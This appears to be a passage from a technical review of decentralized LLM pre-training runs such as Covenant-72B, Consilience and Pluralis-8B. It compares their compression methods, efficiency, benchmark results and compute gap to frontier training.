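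The finished Consilience checkpoint was weak. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multi-subject exam where guessing gives 25%. INTELLECT-1, which had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on slightly less data, scored 32.7% in the same evaluation. Consilience had learned something, since it nearly matched INTELLECT-1 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense (76.1% against 77.4%).

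Nous Research's statement on ending the run does not mention the scores. The company had said beforehand that it chose broad data over data that raises benchmark results, and that the first release would skip annealing, a final phase of training on higher-quality text. Stopping early may also have left the learning rate too high, because training schedules usually lower it towards the end. The data, model design and optimizer all differed from those of other runs, so the result cannot show whether DisTrO lowered the scores.

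Hermes 4.3 provides a better comparison. Nous Research trained it twice from a finished 36-billion-parameter ByteDance base model, once on a conventional cluster with AdamW and once on Psyche with DisTrO. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that 24 Psyche nodes in several datacenters processed a total of 144,000 tokens per second, and that communication overlapped entirely with computation, so it didn't slow training. The Psyche version also did better on a set of downstream tests. This is good evidence that DisTrO can handle post-training at that size, but weaker evidence that it can handle pre-training, where a model has to learn far more from its updates.

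Little is public about Psyche's runs in 2026. In March of that year, Nous Research's forum page *Psyche Network Training Runs* listed no discussion newer than March 2025.

### SparseLoCo

Covenant AI develops training software on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants for computing work. Its method, SparseLoCo, has nodes take many inner steps alone, as in DiLoCo, and then send a sparse, quantized pseudo-gradient. For node r, with pseudo-gradient Δᵣ and unsent remainder eᵣ, one exchange works as follows:

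- The node compresses its update: Δ̂ᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ)), where Q rounds the selected numbers to 2 bits.
- It stores what it did not send: eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ − Δ̂ᵣ.
- All R nodes average the messages and update the model: θ ← θ − α(Δ̂₁ + … + Δ̂_R)/R.

The last formula omits DiLoCo's outer momentum. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* that simply adding top-k sparsification to DiLoCo gave poor results, probably because the momentum kept amplifying the few large numbers the nodes sent. In SparseLoCo, the remainder eᵣ replaces the momentum, since it also carries past changes forward. The researchers compared the methods by training a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with eight nodes.

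| Method | Exchange every | Numbers sent | Message size | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, data parallelism | step | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 15 steps | 100% | 512 MB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | step | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 15 steps | 3.12% | 17 MB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 15 steps | 0.78% | 5 MB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo nearly matched AdamW at its best setting, and the cosine transform that helped DeMo made it slightly worse. But Covenant-72B used harsher settings, with peers sending 1.56% of the numbers every 30 steps. In the small tests with 16 nodes, sending 1.56% gave a loss of 2.76 when nodes exchanged updates every 15 steps and 2.92 when they did so every 50, compared with 2.69 for AdamW. The penalty may be different for a model 140 times larger, but nobody has trained one that size with both SparseLoCo and AdamW.

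### How Covenant-72B worked

Covenant AI started the run in September 2025 and trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The token count is an estimate because peers submit only their pseudo-gradients. Anyone could join in principle, but each peer needed at least eight B200 GPUs, which most individuals can't afford. At least 70 peers contributed at some point.

In each round, peers computed for 20 minutes and then sent 64 of every 4,096 numbers in their update. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. This shrank each block of 4,096 from 131,072 bits to 896, the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report. That figure assumes the uncompressed numbers are 32-bit; with 16-bit numbers, it would be 73-fold. Exchanging updates every 30 steps instead of every step multiplies the 146-fold saving by 30, to about 4,400-fold.

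That figure again counts the size of messages sent. With 20 peers, each peer downloads the other 19 peers' messages every round. Downloads are about 440 times smaller than with a 32-bit ring all-reduce at every step. INTELLECT-1's saving was 400-fold, so Covenant-72B's improvement over it is almost entirely in uploads.

Each peer uploaded a single copy of its message to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a commercial cloud company, and the other peers downloaded it from there. This kept uploads small and left a time-stamped record, but it made an otherwise decentralized run dependent on one company's servers.

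An open run also has to detect useless or harmful contributions. In Covenant AI's scoring system, Gauntlet, a participant called a validator applies a peer's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small batch of text. The validator tests only some peers each round and keeps a running ranking. It also compares the improvement on text assigned to the peer with the improvement on other text. A peer whose update helps more on the other text probably copied someone else's work and receives a negative score. The system also scales updates to a similar size before averaging them, so that no one peer dominates.

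The run accepted at most 20 contributions per round. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates and 16.9 were used, so about three in ten submissions went unused. Utilization figures do not account for this lost work. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* also reports that the validator sometimes ran out of memory, which could leave peers with outdated copies of the model.

### Did the exchange really take 70 seconds?

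Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds on average, giving a compute utilization of 94.5%, with each node limited to 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. The 70-second average is inconsistent with those limits. At 14 bits per selected value, a message from the 72.7-billion-parameter model is about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 Mb/s would take 145 seconds, and downloading 19 such messages, or 38 GB, at 500 Mb/s would take about 10 minutes.

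One possible explanation is that the limits applied to each GPU. Eight GPUs would then have 4 Gb/s for downloads together, enough to fetch 38 GB in 76 seconds. Sarfi and colleagues describe the 70 seconds as a test measurement on one node, but do not mention a limit per GPU. The utilization figure is plausible, since Covenant AI separately reported a communication overhead of 6% during the run, but achieving it probably required links of around 4 Gb/s. With 500 Mb/s per node, utilization would be at most 66%.

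### How good was Covenant-72B?

Lidin and colleagues compared the base model with two conventionally trained models of similar size, the LLM360 project's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023.

| | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 40B | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Training tokens | 1.2T | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
| MMLU | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
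| ARC-Easy | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| HellaSwag | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| PIQA | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

Covenant-72B scores highest on MMLU and ARC-Easy but below both conventional models on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and OpenBookQA. Its performance is clearly comparable to theirs and far better than Consilience's, and it was trained on fewer tokens than either conventional model.

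As with INTELLECT-1, the comparison is not controlled, because the models also differ in their data, tokenizers and training recipes. Such differences can change the MMLU score by several points. Covenant-72B scored 62.5, below both conventional models, before annealing on 14 billion tokens of selected text, about 27% of it instruction data, raised its score to 67.1. Sarfi and colleagues considered an exact comparison at this scale too costly and complicated to attempt.

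## How far behind frontier training are these runs, and what do the bandwidth savings cost?

INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B used more compute than any other known pre-training runs over the internet. The table lists their training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10B | 40B | 72B |
| Training tokens | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T |
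| Training compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Nodes | 4 to 14 | — | up to 20 per round |
| Exchange interval | 100 steps | 1 step | 30 steps |
| Reported compression ratio | 400 | — | 146 |
| Baseline for the ratio | 32-bit gradient, every step | — | one 32-bit pseudo-gradient |

INTELLECT-1's ratio includes the saving from exchanging less often, and Covenant-72B's does not.

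No group appears to have completed a larger run since Covenant AI released Covenant-72B in March 2026. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with more parameters, which Macrocosmos stopped training after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens. That run used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 700 times less than Covenant-72B. Pluralis Research, which splits models across nodes, used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP for its largest run.

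### The gap in compute

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Those runs ranged from 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the figure is only a rough order of magnitude.

The newest datacenters could widen the gap. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second. In 100 days, the site could perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 5,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Some open research projects also now use more compute than the internet runs. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the Marin project is using donated GPUs to train a model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens. That takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Pre-training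 was due to finish on December 1, 2026.

Epoch AI also estimated the speed of Covenant AI's network, the largest it found, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier datacenter. This probably understates the gap. At that speed, the network would have finished training Covenant-72B in about six days, but the run began in September 2025 and was still going in late December. The run's average speed was therefore at most about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, about 5,000 times slower than the Fairwater estimate.

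### Are internet runs catching up?

Epoch AI found that decentralized training compute had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute had recently grown 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. A 1,000-fold gap would close in five years, since 4⁵ is about 1,000. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold.

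Compute for the runs in the table grew more slowly. It rose 8-fold in the 16 months between the end of INTELLECT-1 and the release of Covenant-72B, or about 5-fold a year, which is no faster than at the frontier. If nobody has completed a larger run since, growth over the past two years has been less than 3-fold a year, and the gap with the frontier has widened. With so few runs, a single large one could change these estimates.

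Epoch AI expects finding enough hardware to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. INTELLECT-1 saved bandwidth only by exchanging data infrequently and using 8-bit numbers. Switching to 4-bit numbers and sending a quarter as many would allow a model 8 times larger to be trained over the same links. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so training that model would take about 64 times the compute.

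Epoch AI used two earlier examples to estimate how much hardware a training network might attract. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network, whose participants earn money, uses equipment worth about $30 billion. The same sum would pay for a one-gigawatt AI datacenter, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

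From these examples, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, enough for three to six years of growth at the current rate. It does not expect internet runs to reach the frontier this decade. The frontier is also moving, which makes catching up harder than the Bitcoin comparison suggests. If Covenant-72B's successors grew 20-fold a year for five years, the last would need about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 500 times as much as the Bitcoin-sized network could supply. Better chips would increase what the network could supply, but frontier developers would have them too.

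Supporters of decentralized training are more optimistic. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, the cryptocurrency investor Brukhman (2026) describes decentralized networks as a third competitor closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. The long-term growth rate partly supports this view, but the runs since 2024 do not.

Cruz makes an economic case instead. Participants in Covenant-72B needed a server that costs about $50 an hour to rent. Macrocosmos spread each copy of its 100-billion-parameter model over 16 older GPUs, at $20 an hour in total, or $1.25 per participant. This makes it much cheaper to take part, but not to train a model. By Nvidia's specifications, the eight newer GPUs in a Covenant server perform more than three times as many operations per second as the 16 older ones, so they provide more compute per dollar at these prices.

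The size of the gap also matters for regulation. Many proposals for monitoring AI rely on frontier training happening in a few large datacenters, where governments can track the hardware. Epoch AI points out that internet training limits these rules to models too large to train that way, because developers could train smaller ones outside those datacenters. The limit is currently around the scale of Covenant-72B, and a network the size of Folding@home would raise it about 40-fold.

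### The cost of adding nodes

Reaching frontier scale with small servers would require thousands of nodes, and DiLoCo uses compute less efficiently as the number of nodes grows. Epoch AI calculates from measurements by Charles and colleagues that eight nodes need about 1.5 times as much compute as one node to produce an equally good model.

Epoch AI extends this to a 6-fold penalty at 10,000 nodes. The figure follows if every 8-fold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, so that N nodes need about N^0.195 times as much as one node. The largest datacenters have the equivalent of 300,000 H100 GPUs, which would make 37,500 eight-GPU nodes, with a penalty of nearly 8-fold by the same formula.

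These are rough estimates, as Epoch AI acknowledges. They extrapolate a trend measured over three doublings in the number of nodes to more than thirteen doublings, and nobody has trained a language model with DiLoCo on thousands of nodes. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* provides some evidence that the penalty could rise faster. After 10 billion tokens, DiLoCo's perplexity was 6% higher than that of data parallelism with eight nodes, and 16% higher with 16 nodes and the same total batch size.

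Saving bandwidth may hurt performance less in larger models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that its method improves relative to data parallelism as models grow, as Charles and colleagues observed for DiLoCo. With Decoupled DiLoCo, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens by eight groups of chips averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 with data parallelism. The small gap is reassuring for runs with few nodes, but benchmark averages are coarse and could hide a moderate loss of efficiency.

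Developers can also avoid the penalty by using fewer, larger nodes, as Covenant AI did. But each node in a 20-node frontier run would need a large datacenter, which few participants could supply.

### The cost of exchanging less often

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, published by Pluralis Research in June 2026, measured how the exchange interval affects utilization and learning, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight nodes. The perplexity figures come from real training on 10 billion tokens, and the utilization figures come from a simulation of slow links.

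| Method | Perplexity | Utilization at 100 Mb/s | Utilization at 200 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 17.53 | 1% | 1% |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 100 steps | 18.65 | 36% | 53% |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | 22.67 | 74% | 85% |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 1,000 steps | 28.17 | 85% | 92% |

Going from 100 steps to 1,000 more than doubles utilization on the slower link, but raises perplexity by half.

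This is much worse than the 2.9% increase in DeepMind's 2023 experiments. One likely reason is that the run was short. Its ten billion tokens took only about 19,000 steps, so nodes that combined their work every 1,000 steps did so only about 19 times. Another is that DeepMind's models started from a partly trained copy. Model size may matter too, since Pluralis found that a 160-million-parameter model tolerated long intervals better than larger ones.

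Even so, DiLoCo's lower quality per token is worth accepting when data is plentiful and bandwidth is scarce. Synchronizing every 100 steps on the 100 Mb/s link, it could process 30 billion tokens in roughly a tenth of the time that data parallelism would need for 10 billion. With the extra data, it reached a perplexity of 15.52, compared with 17.53 for data parallelism.

Overlapping communication with training can reduce the waiting further. In one variant from the same paper, nodes average the previous round's parameters in the background while they train from their own latest version. At 200 Mb/s, this raised utilization from 53% to 100%, but perplexity after 30 billion tokens rose from 15.52 to 15.91. Training on one trillion tokens would take an estimated 16 weeks instead of 29.

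These results also cast doubt on a projection for Orion-100B. Its nodes took about 10 steps between exchanges and spent 82% of the time training. Cruz expects that exchanging every 100 steps would raise training time to 97.8% with no effect on quality. The 97.8% follows from the timings, but the effect on quality is untested. The run lasted only about 280 steps, too few to show how good a model this method would produce.

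Epoch AI judges INTELLECT-1's loss of quality to have been modest. On Epoch's index of general capability, the model ranks close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained conventionally at around the same time with a similar amount of compute.

### Splitting the model across nodes

DiLoCo and DeMo require every node to hold the whole model, so the node with the least memory limits the model's size. Pluralis Research removes this limit with pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers into consecutive stages. Each node holds one stage, and several nodes hold the same stage so that training can continue when one leaves.

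Text passes through the stages in order. Each node sends its activations, the intermediate results for every token, to the next node, which continues the calculation. Gradients then pass back through the stages in reverse order, so nodes need to communicate throughout every training step, not just after it.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model that represents each token with 5,120 numbers at every boundary. At 32-bit precision, a sequence of 4,096 tokens is 671 megabits, which takes more than 3 seconds to send over a 200 Mb/s link. Training requires a huge number of such transfers, which would normally take far too much bandwidth.

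Pluralis reduces the traffic between stages by changing the model. It restricts what each layer can add to the activations to a small set of directions that all stages share. Each layer's output weights have the form W = ZUᵀ, where the columns of U are the k shared directions, and training adjusts only Z. For each token, the sender subtracts some fixed values that the receiver already has and sends the k coordinates of the result along the shared directions. The receiver multiplies these by Uᵀ and adds the fixed values back to recover the activations. With k of about 51 instead of 5,120, traffic falls 100-fold and a transfer takes about 0.03 seconds.

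Unlike quantization or top-k sparsification, this compression loses no information in transit. However, it restricts the model to fewer adjustable parameters, which could harm learning. Avraham and colleagues found no such harm in tests with 1 billion parameters.

Copies of the same stage make their own updates. To stay in agreement, they also average a small fraction of their parameters in the background every 20 steps.

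The method works better as models grow. Doubling the number of values per token doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within them, so each node has more time to send data while it computes. Adding stages partly offsets this gain, because each sequence then makes more trips across the network.

### How efficient was Pluralis-8B?

Pluralis tested the system in a public run in 2026. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer GPUs, helped train the 8.6-billion-parameter model on about 500 billion tokens. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that such turnover caused problems in an earlier Pluralis run, where some nodes managed to average with only 10% of their peers.

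A dashboard snapshot from May 2026, Pluralis' *Agora*, gives the efficiency partway through the run.

| | Pluralis-8B | Centralized baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, per teraFLOP per second of hardware | 4.27 | 6.74 |
| MFU | 20.5% | 40% |

The first row implies 63% of the baseline's efficiency, and the second only 51%. The first is the better comparison because the 40% figure probably counts operations that the Pluralis figure leaves out. At six operations per parameter and token, the baseline's 6.74 tokens correspond to an MFU of about 32%. The final result was almost the same, at 4.2 tokens and 63%. A run at that efficiency needs about 1.6 times as much hardware to finish in the same time.

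Part of this loss comes from saving memory rather than from slow links. Nodes discard their intermediate results and calculate them again when the gradients come back. This raises the arithmetic from six operations per parameter per token to eight, which alone would reduce efficiency to 75% of that of a system that kept the results.

The evidence on quality is stronger for this run than for INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B, because Pluralis compared the run with a centralized reference run. Avraham and colleagues report that its loss stayed close to the reference throughout and ended within a small margin of it.

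The run was less decentralized than the number of contributors suggests. In the May snapshot, Pluralis's own machines supplied 92% of the compute. The contributors' share probably rose later, since the run's speed increased from 122,000 to about 170,000 tokens per second. If all the added hardware came from contributors, they would have supplied about a third of the compute at the higher speed. Only Pluralis's machines averaged the parameters, because a contributor might leave halfway through. A central service also decided who could join. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run depended on Pluralis's machines.

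Pluralis has since trained a 13-billion-parameter model using nodes that pass activations directly to one another instead of through a coordinating machine. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes this September 2026 run as a systems test. The run trained on only 62.4 billion tokens, so it used less than a fifth of the compute of the 8-billion-parameter run.

### Training between datacenters

Large AI companies also train across several sites, usually because no one place can supply enough power. Their conditions are much easier, since they own or rent all the machines, connect them with dedicated fibre and do not have to check for cheating. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) lists Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies developing networks for multi-site clusters.

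Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, belongs to this setting. It is meant to limit the effect of hardware failures as well as save bandwidth. In ordinary data parallelism, one broken chip can stop all the others, and with enough chips something is nearly always broken. With Decoupled DiLoCo, a failure stops only one group of chips.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* estimates the benefit by simulating 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year. Data parallelism that could continue with fewer chips after a failure spent 58% of the available chip time on useful training. Splitting the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88%. Real models trained under these simulated failures had benchmark scores close to those of models trained with data parallelism. The experiments used at most thousands of physical chips, so the results for larger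 systems depend on the simulation.

The method can also use spare capacity available for only part of the day. In an experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, Google started with four groups of chips and at times increased the number to 16. With total compute held constant, this cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for data parallelism with the same extra chips.

These advances do not necessarily help internet runs catch up, because frontier developers can use the same methods to connect far more hardware. They also pose a problem for regulators. Epoch AI considers compute relatively easy to track when it is spread over several large datacenters with dedicated links, but much harder when it comes from thousands of small contributors on the public internet.
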